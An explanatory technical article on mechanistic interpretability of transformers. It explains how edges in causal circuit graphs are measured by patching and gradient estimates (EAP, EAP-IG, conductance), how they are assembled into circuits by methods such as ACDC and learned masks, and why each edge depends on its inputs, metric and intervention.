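# Causal graphs from interpretability experiments: stating the inputs, metric and intervention behind each edge

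## What does an edge between two model components claim?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal parts. Many of its results are graphs whose nodes are parts of the network. An arrow between two nodes, usually called an edge, stands for the claim that the first part affects the second in a way that matters for something the network does. Researchers find these edges by changing a signal inside the network while it processes some text and recording how the output changes. Each edge therefore depends on which texts they used, how they changed the signal and how they measured the output, but the arrow shows none of these.

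### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the vector as a running sum. After three layers it is

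h₃ = h₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂ + A₃ + M₃

where h₀ is the token's initial vector, the A terms come from attention and the M terms from multi-layer perceptrons, or MLP blocks. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

Attention layers move information between tokens, and each layer contains several heads. At each position in the text, a head computes a weight for each position up to that point, then copies over a transformed version of the information at those positions, scaled by the weights. An MLP block works on one position at a time and applies a non-linear transformation to the information accumulated there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the heads in a layer act independently and add their outputs, so each A term above is a sum with one term per head.

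Since every layer reads the whole sum, the output of a head in the first layer is still there for the last layer to read, unless something in between cancels it. That is why every component can in principle pass information to every later one. Elhage and colleagues make the point with what they call virtual weights: multiply the matrix through which one layer writes by the matrix through which a later layer reads, and the product describes a direct link between the two, however many layers lie between them. (The additive picture leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each read. For a fixed input it roughly amounts to reweighting the terms of the sum.)

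### Connections and measured edges

The architecture therefore fixes a graph of connections before anyone runs an experiment. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of the early work studied, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. These 156 components, plus the input and the output, make 158 nodes. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the number of edges as 32,491, which is the sum of the connections into the heads, the MLP blocks and the output. A head reads the residual stream three times, for its query, key and value. Matching the query against each token's key determines how much the head attends to that token, and the value is what it copies. Each earlier node so has three connections into each head, 31,320 in all. The MLP blocks receive another 1,014 and the output 157.

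The number of possible edges depends on how finely one divides the model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives 10,296 for the same network, counting only a single connection from each earlier head or MLP block into each head. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts the network's parts separately at each token position, which gives roughly 590,000 edges for short prompts in GPT-2 small and about 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that a graph has to be faithful to the model's computation, but that more than one graph can meet this requirement. Still, once the level of detail is chosen, there is no uncertainty about the connections.

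A measured edge is a connection together with an estimate of how much it matters for some behaviour. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) uses separate notation for the connections and for the choice of which ones matter. The model alone determines the set of candidate pathways. A mask of ones and zeros then marks which pathways to keep for a given model and task, where a task consists of prompt pairs and a metric. A different task gives the same connections a different mask. The masks tend to be very sparse. For the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, Conmy and colleagues' algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges.

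### A running example: indirect object identification

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", GPT-2 small usually continues with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues generated their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects.

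The metric is a number that measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. A language model outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The usual metric for IOI is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. A difference of 3.56 means the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but its average probability was only 49%, so performance on even this simple behaviour can look near-perfect or middling depending on the metric.

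Researchers also need a corrupted prompt to compare with the clean one, which shows the behaviour. The two prompts match except for the relevant information. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave an apple to". Neither "Mary" nor "John" now repeats, and the model assigns them about equal probability. Wang and colleagues replace all the names with three unrelated random ones.

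*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment as three runs of the model. The first two runs process the clean prompt and the corrupted prompt, and the computer stores the internal signals from each. In the third, the researcher swaps one stored signal into a run on the other prompt and lets the rest of the computation proceed, which is called patching. Putting a corrupted signal into a clean run (noising) tests whether the model needs the original signal. Putting a clean signal into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether that signal is enough to restore the behaviour.

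Ablation is the broader term for any replacement meant to remove the information a signal carries, whether with zeros, an average, noise or a value from another input. People use these terms loosely, and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that "activation patching" can also mean setting a signal to zero or adding noise to it.

Patching a whole component changes what every later component reads from it, while patching an edge changes what only one later component reads. If head *u* wrote the vector z in the clean run and z′ in the corrupted run, patching the edge from *u* to a later component *v* means subtracting z from the input of *v* and adding z′. The inputs of other components then change only through the change in *v*'s output.

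Wang and colleagues did this with a technique they named path patching. They studied heads that feed the "name mover" heads, which copy a name to the output in this task. Head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) sends a signal into the name movers' queries. When they replaced that signal with its value from a prompt with three random names, the average logit difference fell significantly. Patching three other heads in the same way had the same effect. The edges from these four heads to the name movers in their diagram are based on these results.

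### The effect of an edge

In general form, the effect of an edge is

effect(u → v) = average over inputs x in D of [ m(x, with u → v altered) − m(x) ]

D is the input class, which is the set or distribution of inputs we average over, and m is the metric. "Altered" stands for the intervention, which is defined by where it acts, what replaces the signal and what stays fixed.

With this order of subtraction, an edge that supports the behaviour gets a negative number, since altering it makes the metric fall. Other edges get a positive number. When Wang and colleagues patched the direct routes from heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the output, the logit difference rose, which means these heads had been pushing the output away from the right answer. Conventions vary, so a reader comparing two graphs has to check which one each uses. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues,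 2024) subtracts in the opposite order. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) takes the absolute value, which discards the sign, and keeps an edge if the result exceeds a threshold.

The formula has no value until the input class D, the metric m and the intervention are specified. The logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong name is meaningless on text without names, so D cannot default to "all text" for this metric. There is no natural default metric either. The logit difference and the probability of "Mary" are both reasonable measures of the same output, but raising the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally changes the probability without changing the logit difference.

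The intervention matters at least as much, as an IOI example shows without running an experiment. In GPT-2, a signal at any token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Hanna and colleagues' corrupted prompt is identical to the clean one up to the second "John", so every signal at the earlier token "Mary" is the same in both runs. Patching any of these signals replaces a vector with itself and has exactly zero effect. Wang and colleagues' corruption replaces "Mary" with another name, so the same patch can have a large effect. Both results would be correct, because the first corruption removes only the information about which name repeats, while the second also removes the names themselves, and an edge can carry one kind of information without the other.

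Mueller, Geiger and colleagues say that the corrupted input largely defines the task, and that the metric defines it too. If the corruption swaps one name for a random one, they point out, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which differs from producing the right name. On this view, "head 8.6 affects the name movers" is shorthand for a claim that includes the input class, metric and intervention used to measure the effect in a given model. These conditions make up the edge's scope.

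### Circuits and faithfulness

Researchers usually combine edges into a circuit, a subgraph of components and connections that they claim carries out a behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit for IOI contains 26 attention heads, and they interpret it as a three-step procedure that finds all the names, drops the repeated one, and outputs the one left over.

The usual test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. How closely it survives is the circuit's faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt, but along every edge outside the circuit they send the corrupted signal z′ in place of z. With all edges in the circuit this is the ordinary clean run, and with none it is the corrupted run. They then place the circuit on a scale between the two:

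faithfulness = (c − b′) / (b − b′)

where c is the metric for the circuit, b the metric for the whole model on clean inputs and b′ the metric on corrupted inputs. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the model, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted run. Wang and colleagues used a simpler version, with averages as the replacement signals. Their circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, and they report this as 87% of the model's performance.

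Faithfulness is also an average of a metric over some inputs under some intervention, so a claim about it needs to state all three. Makou and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on a task, and they say that this definition depends on the method. They also warn against treating any one circuit that meets it as *the* mechanism.

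### Why an open network does not settle the matter

Anyone with a network's weights can read every parameter and record every signal, which is better access than most sciences have to what they study. They can also run the same sentence with and without any intervention they choose. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) compares this with medicine, where nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. For one prompt, one metric and one replacement signal, a researcher can therefore compute the effect of an edge directly.

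A causal graph is supposed to describe what the model does on a kind of sentence, not only on one sentence about Mary and John, and that description is a summary over inputs. Because the network is non-linear, an edge's effect on one prompt does not determine its effect on the next. A single prompt therefore can't supply the summary, which has to be defined over a population of inputs.

An edge needs stated inputs even when the weights can be read directly, because a large weight may contribute little to the model's predictions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note from Anthropic, gives an example from a model that is about as transparent as a language model can be, with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The note computes the virtual weights between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs, about 331 million in total. The largest direct weight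 from the token "IN" to the output favours the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. The connection is real and strong, but competing pathways outweigh it, so its effect on the predictions is small and harmful.

This was not an isolated case. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output increased the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 0.01 nats. Identifying those weights required averaging their effects over about 537 million tokens of text. A single weight typically helped on some tokens and hurt on others, so even a careful average can hide much of this variation. The result comes from a tiny model, but I see no reason why larger models would be easier to interpret from their weights.

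### Where the practice came from

Defining a cause by what would have happened without it goes back to the philosopher David Lewis in 1973, according to Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues. They trace the separation of direct from indirect effects to work by statisticians and the computer scientist Judea Pearl between 1992 and 2001. In Pearl's example, a drug gives some patients a headache, and they take aspirin for it. The aspirin also affects the disease, so the drug has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

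Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, like the aspirin. They gave GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that" and measured the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", which was about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. They could then measure how much of that change came through a single neuron by leaving "nurse" in the text and setting the neuron to the value it takes for "man", an intervention now called patching.

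The idea of circuits came from separate work on image models. Barez and colleagues credit Chris Olah and colleagues with first, in 2020, describing networks as interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. Elhage and colleagues applied this approach to transformers in 2021. In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues combined it with causal mediation and traced the circuit by hand, working backwards from the output. Conmy and colleagues automated that search in 2023.

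By 2026, Tan and colleagues were training one neural network on known circuits to predict circuits for models and tasks it had not seen. On 16 held-out cases, all small models built to contain a known circuit, its median score was 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every true edge ranks above every false one. Each case still had its own prompt pairs and metric.

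## How is the effect of one edge measured?

A researcher can swap a component's signal for every later component that reads it, for only one of them, or along a single route through several of them. These interventions give different numbers, and a network small enough to work by hand shows why. It has an input x, two components A and B, and an output y:

a = x
b = 2·max(0, a − 1)
y = a + b

A copies the input x. B doubles the amount by which A's signal exceeds 1, and returns zero if it doesn't exceed 1. The output y is the sum of the two signals, as in a residual stream. A therefore connects to both B and the output. The clean input is x = 3, which gives a = 3, b = 4 and y = 7. The replacement signals come from a run on x = 1, where a = 1, b = 0 and y = 1. The metric is y.

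### Patching a whole component

When we patch a whole component, everything after it recomputes from the new signal. In the toy network, setting a to 1 makes B return 0, so y falls from 7 to 1 and the effect is −6.

This is the total effect of A, since it includes every consequence of the change. Part of it goes straight to the output (the direct effect, −2) and part goes through B (the indirect effect, −4).

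Researchers sometimes want to measure the total effect. Wang and colleagues patched the whole outputs of head 8.6 and the three other heads that feed the name movers, using prompts with the first two names swapped. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name now had the higher logit on average. They patched whole outputs because some of the heads that write the answer depend on one another, and patching isolated paths would have ignored that. However, a total effect doesn't show which later component used the signal.

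### Patching one edge

To patch only the edge from a sender *u* to a receiver *v*, we use the subtraction and addition described earlier:

patched input of v = input of v − z + z′

Here z is the sender's output in the current run and z′ is its output on the corrupted prompt. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used this rule on a recurrent model whose layers add their outputs to a residual stream. They took z from the same run as the receiver's input, which matters when several patches are active, because an earlier patch may already have changed the sender's output. They edited a copy of the receiver's input because an edit to the residual stream itself would have reached every later layer.

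In the toy network, the output normally receives 3 + 4 = 7. Patching the edge from A to the output changes this to 7 − 3 + 1 = 5. Patching the edge from A to B changes B's input to 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so B returns 0, while the output still receives A's original value of 3.

| What we patch | B reads | The output adds | y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 + 4 | 7 | |
| Component A | 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 | −6 |
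| Edge A to B | 1 | 3 + 0 | 3 | −4 |
| Edge A to output | 3 | 1 + 4 | 5 | −2 |

The two edge effects add up to the component's effect because this output is a plain sum. In real networks, edge effects need not add up this way. Even a single edge is less isolated in a transformer than in the toy example. The receiver normalises its input after the edit, so swapping one sender's signal can slightly rescale what the receiver gets from all the others.

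The −4 is the change in y after everything downstream of B has recomputed. The intervention therefore isolates only the connection from sender to receiver, and the change travels from the receiver to y by every available route.

### What counts as "direct"?

The path patching procedure in the IOI study takes four passes through the model:

1. Run the model on the prompt with three random names and store every signal.
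2. Run it on the IOI prompt and store every signal.
3. Run it on the IOI prompt again. Hold every attention head at its output from pass 2, except the sender, which gets its output from pass 1. Recompute the MLP blocks and layer normalisation as usual. Store the query, key or value that each receiver would now compute.
4. Run it on the IOI prompt once more, give the receivers these stored values, recompute everything after them, and read off the logit difference.

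Wang and colleagues compared the result of pass 4 with the ordinary logit difference, averaging over more than 200 prompt pairs. To measure a head's effect on the logits, they used the final state of the residual stream as the receiver.

Holding the other heads fixed in pass 3 blocks every route from sender to receiver that runs through another head. The MLP blocks are recomputed, so the sender can still affect the receiver through them. A "direct" path in this study can therefore pass through any number of MLP blocks as well as residual connections. For example, the MLP block of layer 8 lies between head 8.6 and the name mover head 9.9, so the edge between these heads in the IOI diagram covers both the route through that block and the route that bypasses it. In the graph that Hanna and colleagues use, MLP blocks are nodes, so the route through the block consists of two other edges.

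The two conventions can give very different numbers for the same network. Suppose A is an attention head and B is an MLP block. Under the IOI study's convention, B recomputes, and the direct effect of A on the output is −6. If B is instead treated as its own node and held fixed, the direct effect is −2. A report of a direct effect needs to list what was held fixed so that readers can tell which effect was measured.

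Measuring only direct effects on the output also misses a lot under either convention. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that a component at any token position before the last has no direct effect on the prediction and can influence it only through the attention heads that carry its information forward. Head 8.6 matters for IOI mainly through its effect on the name movers, so searching only for direct effects on the logits would be a poor way to find it.

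### Longer paths

Patching the edge from A to B changes B's output for every component that receives it. If C and D both receive B's output and we want to measure only the path from A through B to C, we have to give C the changed output and D the original.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, do this for any set of paths by copying parts of the graph. Wherever several components read one signal, each reader gets its own copy of everything that produced it. When the copying reaches the input, each copy of the input belongs to exactly one path. For a residual network with two layers f₀ and f₁, this gives

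y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

In an ordinary run, all four x's are equal. Replacing only x₃ patches the path through both layers. Replacing x₃ and x₁ patches all of f₀. The method is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect.

The number of paths doubles with each layer. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, so it has more than 16 million paths even before splitting the attention layers into heads. These are too many to measure one by one, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues test claims about groups of paths. They keep the original input on the paths claimed to be important and use another input on all the others.

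One of their tests concerned induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. In a two-layer model without MLP blocks, they tested the claim that the value input to these heads at each position depends only on the token at that position, through the direct path from the embedding. The claim scored 64.1%, where 0% is no better than ignoring the induction heads and 100% means the same loss as the full model on every example. When they added the eight paths that run from the same token through a first-layer head, the score rose to 86.2%. A diagram with only the direct path would therefore have left out a good part of the signal.

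### The same edge under other conditions

The edge from A to B has an effect of −4 on metric y when the clean input is input 3 and the replacement comes from input 1. Changing the metric or either input can reduce the effect to zero.

If the inputs are between 0 and 1 and the patched values come from other inputs in that range, A's signal never exceeds 1, so B always returns 0 and the edge's effect is 0.

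With x = 3 and the replacement from x = 1, as before, the metric could instead be whether y is above 2. Patching the edge moves y from 7 to 3. Both values are above 2, so the effect is 0 again.

With y as the metric again, the next patch replaces a with its mean over x = 2, 3 and 4. That mean is 3, so the patch changes nothing at x = 3. The effects at the three inputs are +2, 0 and −2, so the average effect is also zero. The average size of the effect, ignoring signs, is 4/3. Kramár and colleagues average sizes in their fast estimates so that opposite signs can't cancel, though this loses the direction of the effect.

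The formula for B stayed the same throughout, so only the scope accounts for the differences.

### Estimating every edge at once

Measuring edges by actual patching takes one forward pass per edge for each prompt pair. Measuring GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges on 1,000 prompt pairs therefore takes over 32 million passes. Finer components require many more. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron-level nodes in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens, and there would be far more edges than nodes.

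Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients. The gradient of the metric at a component's input tells us how fast the metric would change if we nudged each number in that input. Edge attribution patching (EAP), the method of Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, multiplies this rate by the change in the sender's signal:

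EAP(u → v) = (z′ − z) · ∇ᵥm(x)

Here ∇ᵥm(x) is the gradient at the input of *v* on the clean prompt. Because that input is a sum, the gradient is the same for every edge into *v*. One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives all the changes in signal, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. After these three passes, scoring each edge takes only a dot product.

EAP assumes that the metric changes linearly from z to z′. In the toy network, the gradient at B's input is 2 when x = 3. For the replacement a = 1, EAP gives (1 − 3) × 2 = −4, which matches the true effect. For a = 0 it gives −6, but the true effect is still −4 because B stops falling once its input reaches 1. EAP can also underestimate the size of an effect. If the clean input is 0 and the replacement is 3, the gradient is zero, so EAP gives 0 where the true effect is +4.

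Errors like these are common in real models. Syed and colleagues compared EAP with real patching on a small model that completes Python documentation strings. EAP's estimates correlated weakly with the patching results (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. For the worst outliers, they moved the signal gradually from clean to corrupted and found that the metric followed a curve that was steepest at the clean end, where EAP takes its gradient.

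Kramár and colleagues identify two ways in which gradients miss important components of transformers:

- **Saturated attention.** When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes in its query or keys barely move the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero. A full swap may still send the attention elsewhere. Their remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only from there on. For all queries and keys together, this costs less than two forward passes.
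- **Cancellation.** Suppose a signal has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a total of +1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 0.1, a tenth of the true total. Their remedy is to repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and to average the sizes of the results. On large sets of prompts this helps less, since the cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt pair.

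EAP fails completely with one popular metric, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions after the patch are from its original predictions. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient on the clean prompt is zero for every edge.

### Integrated gradients

Hanna and colleagues' remedy for flat gradients, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. The blending happens in the token embeddings, since one can't mix two words but can mix their vectors. With x and x′ standing for the clean and corrupted embeddings and K for the number of steps,

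EAP-IG(u → v) = (z′ − z) · (1/K) Σₖ ∇ᵥm(x′ + (k/K)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to K

With one step, EAP-IG is the same as plain EAP. In the toy network with replacement 0, five steps take gradients at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradients are 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, which average 1.6, so the score is −3 × 1.6 = −4.8. More steps bring the score closer to the true effect of −4. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because the gradient at the blended inputs is generally not zero.

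*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how models come to refuse requests, takes each gradient at the middle of its step instead of the end. For smooth functions, the error then shrinks with the square of the number of steps, without extra computation. The toy function has a kink, so it doesn't get the full benefit, but five midpoints still halve the error, giving −3.6.

Hanna and colleagues used five steps and found that three would have been enough for the circuits they tested. One of their explanations for needing so few is that an accurate integral may not matter much for finding good circuits. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with real patching than EAP's did on all six of their tasks, always above 0.8. However, its errors were not consistently smaller, and its ranking of the full list of edges matched the real ranking less well than EAP's did. It did better on roughly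 the top 50 edges, which decide whether a small circuit works. EAP-IG is probably a good way to find the most important edges but a poor way to measure their effects.

EAP-IG remains a standard choice, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, recommends it as the default. The toolkit also offers EAP-GP, which replaces the straight line between the inputs with a path meant to avoid flat regions and takes roughly twice the computation. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that EAP and EAP-IG both need a corrupted prompt aligned with the clean one. The estimates are faster than patching but depend just as much on the choice of replacement.

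### Conductance

EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the signal. This gives every step equal weight, even if the signal did most of its moving in one of them. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, weight each gradient by how far the signal moved during that step:

CEAP(u → v) = Σₖ ∇ᵥm(xₖ) · (zₖ₊₁ − zₖ), for k = 0 to K − 1

Here x₀ is the clean input, x_K is the corrupted input, and zₖ is the sender's output at step k. Wu and colleagues go from corrupted to clean, which flips the sign. As the number of steps grows, this sum approaches a quantity called conductance, which gives conductance-based EAP its name.

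Their example of the difference has two branches that add up to the output, with an input that moves from 0 to 3. The signal in the first branch rises by 1/3, then by 1, then by 1/3 over the three unit intervals. The output follows this signal one for one in the outer intervals and ignores it in the middle, so the branch contributes 2/3. The other branch contributes 1. Integrated gradients take the first branch's average gradient, 2/3, and multiply it by the total movement, 5/3, which gives 10/9. For the other branch they give the correct 1, so the less important branch comes out on top. Conductance gives 2/3 and 1. (Wu and colleagues print the integrated-gradient scores as 10/3 and 3, three times too large, but the order is the same.)

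They prove that this holds for any output that is a sum of separate branches. Conductance gives one branch a larger absolute score than another if and only if patching that branch changes the output more. This is because adding up gradient times movement along a branch gives exactly the change in that branch's contribution. They call this property additive order preservation and use the example above to show that integrated gradients lack it.

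The theorem doesn't cover signals that interact, as they do in transformers. For example, an attention head multiplies attention weights by values. When signals interact, a more principled score can be a worse estimate of the effect of patching a single edge. If y = p × q and both signals go from 1 to 0, patching either one alone changes y from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. Plain EAP gives −1 for each signal, which happens to be exact. Conductance and integrated gradients each give −1/2, because they move both signals together and split the change between them.

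CEAP's circuits varied less from one sample of prompts to the next, but they were not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's. Wu and colleagues suggest that faithfulness did not consistently improve because, once we ablate the edges outside a circuit, the remaining signals no longer follow the path along which the method scored them.

All three estimates also need a metric with a useful gradient. If the metric is whether y is above 2, replacing the whole of component A with its value at x = 1 changes the answer from yes to no. But the gradient of that metric is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so a gradient method would give an effect of zero.

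### Cost, and checking the estimates

The table gives the approximate compute each method needs to score all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on one prompt pair, and its result for the toy edge from A to B with replacement a = 0.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Toy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real patching | 32,491, plus 2 to store signals | 0 | −4 |
| EAP | 2 | 1 | −6 |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | 6 | 5 | −4.8 |
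| CEAP, 200 steps | about 200 | 200 | −4.02 |

Wu and colleagues used 200 steps for EAP-IG as well as CEAP. At equal step counts the two cost about the same.

Because the estimates take little compute but are unreliable, Kramár and colleagues recommend using them as a filter. They rank components by estimated effect, then patch the top candidates to measure their actual effects. This exposes false positives but not important components that the estimate ranked too low. To check for those, they patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate a statistical upper bound on the largest effect they could have missed. They tested this method on components, and it should also work for edges.

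Measuring edge effects with real patching can be worth the extra compute. When Hanna and colleagues built IOI circuits using the logit difference, the circuits based on real patching scores quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those based on EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6.

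## How are measured edges assembled into a graph?

After measuring or estimating the effects of edges, researchers must decide which edges to draw. They do this in several ways, and an arrow means something different in each.

### Deleting edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the 2023 algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, starts with every edge and deletes the ones that make little difference:

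1. Choose a set of prompt pairs and a threshold τ, and begin with the full graph.
2. Visit the nodes in order, from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time. Send the corrupted signal along that edge, as well as along every edge deleted so far, and measure the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the full model's.
4. If the divergence rose by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.

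After the first deletion, every test runs on a model in which some signals are already corrupted, so the order of the tests can change the result. Suppose three components each add 1 to the output, or 0 when their signals are corrupted. We measure damage as the square of the change in the output, which is roughly how KL divergence behaves when changes are small. Deleting one edge raises the damage from 0 to 1, and deleting a second raises it from 1 to 4. If ACDC only deletes edges that raise the damage by less than 2, it deletes whichever edge it tests first and keeps the other two. A reader of the finished graph would conclude that the deleted edge didn't matter, even though it is identical to the two that remain.

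The threshold τ also affects the graph. At τ = 0.5 all three edges are kept, and at τ = 4 only the last one tested is. Because the threshold applies to each deletion separately, thousands of deletions that each worsen the metric by slightly less than τ can together worsen it a lot.

Conmy and colleagues tested the incoming edges from later layers first and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads first. They report one case where this order affected their results. The choice of replacement signal mattered more than the order. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly when they patched in signals from corrupted inputs, but it recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero when they patched in zeros.

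ACDC keeps an edge if corrupting it raises the divergence by at least the threshold τ, given the edges already deleted at that point. Each edge's prompts, metric and replacement signals are those of the run, and its record should also include τ and the order in which ACDC tested the edges. ACDC continues deleting edges after each test, so an edge's effect in the finished graph can differ from the effect measured when it was tested. This applies especially to edges near the output, which ACDC tests while almost everything upstream is intact.

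### Scoring every edge and keeping the top ones

An approach that takes less compute is to score all the edges in the intact model and keep the top *k*. Syed and colleagues ranked edges by the absolute values of their EAP scores. On two of three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand. On the Python docstring task, running ACDC on the smaller graph that EAP returned worked better than EAP alone.

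The top *k* edges may not form complete routes from input to output. Some will leave a component that has no incoming edges in the graph, and others will enter a component that has no outgoing ones. The last step is to remove these dead ends, repeating until none are left. When the replacement signals come from a corrupted prompt, removing dead ends doesn't change the circuit's output. A component whose inputs are all corrupted computes exactly its corrupted output, so it sends the same signal whether or not we keep its outgoing edges. When the replacements are averages, removing dead ends can change the circuit's output, because a non-linear component given average inputs does not generally produce its average output.

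A greedy alternative builds the graph backwards from the output. At each step it adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the graph, so every edge has a route to the output.

In either kind of graph, each edge had one of the larger estimated effects when the rest of the model was intact. This result applies only to the prompts the scores were averaged over, and to the metric and replacement used. The cut-off makes an edge's inclusion depend on the other edges' scores, so it can drop out when they score higher, even if its own effect stays the same.

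An edge's average score can also hide differences between samples. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nikankin and colleagues found edges with positive scores on some samples from a task and negative scores on others. The team recomputed the scores on many random resamples of the training data and discarded edges whose sign was unstable. They also replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming, which looks for the best complete set of edges instead of adding edges one at a time.

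### Learning a mask

Scores measured one edge at a time can miss what edges do together. Learned masks choose the whole set jointly. Each edge or component gets a number α between 0 and 1, and the model runs with a blend of the two signals:

signal = α · z + (1 − α) · z′

Here z and z′ are the current and corrupted signals, as before. Gradient descent adjusts the α's to preserve the behaviour while a penalty pushes them towards zero, and the researcher then rounds each one to 0 or 1. Finding a circuit of a different size usually requires training again, and the researcher has to tune the balance between preserving the behaviour and applying the penalty.

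Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, removed the penalty. Each edge has a score s, and at every training step the algorithm draws a random budget k. It then sets

α = σ(s + c)

where σ is the logistic function and c is the number that makes the α's add up to k. For three edges with scores 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives masks of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. The algorithm runs the blended model, computes the loss and updates the scores. Because the same scores have to work for every budget, one training run produces a ranking from which we can take a circuit of any size.

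An edge in a learned mask belongs to a set that worked well together on the training prompts, with the chosen loss and replacement signals. Its score ranks it among the other edges but does not estimate how much the output would change if we patched that edge alone.

### How the methods rank

The main public comparison is MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. It covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions on four models. For each method, MIB measures the faithfulness of circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and plots it against size. Two summaries of that curve serve different purposes:

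- **CPR** (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and it rewards circuits that perform the task strongly.
- **CMD** (integrated circuit–model distance) is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, and it rewards circuits that behave like the model.

In the first results, from April 2025, EAP-IG did best overall. Mueller and colleagues also tried a learned mask, which came close on CMD but used too much memory to run on the larger models. Exact patching of every edge had a CMD of 0.02 for IOI on GPT-2 small but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, which has half a billion parameters. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts because exact patching is slow, and that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once.

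A shared task later in 2025 improved on these baselines. Arad and colleagues report these scores for IOI on a private test set:

| Method | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Resampling and optimised selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Average of three gradient scores and a learned mask | 2.43 | 1.88 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

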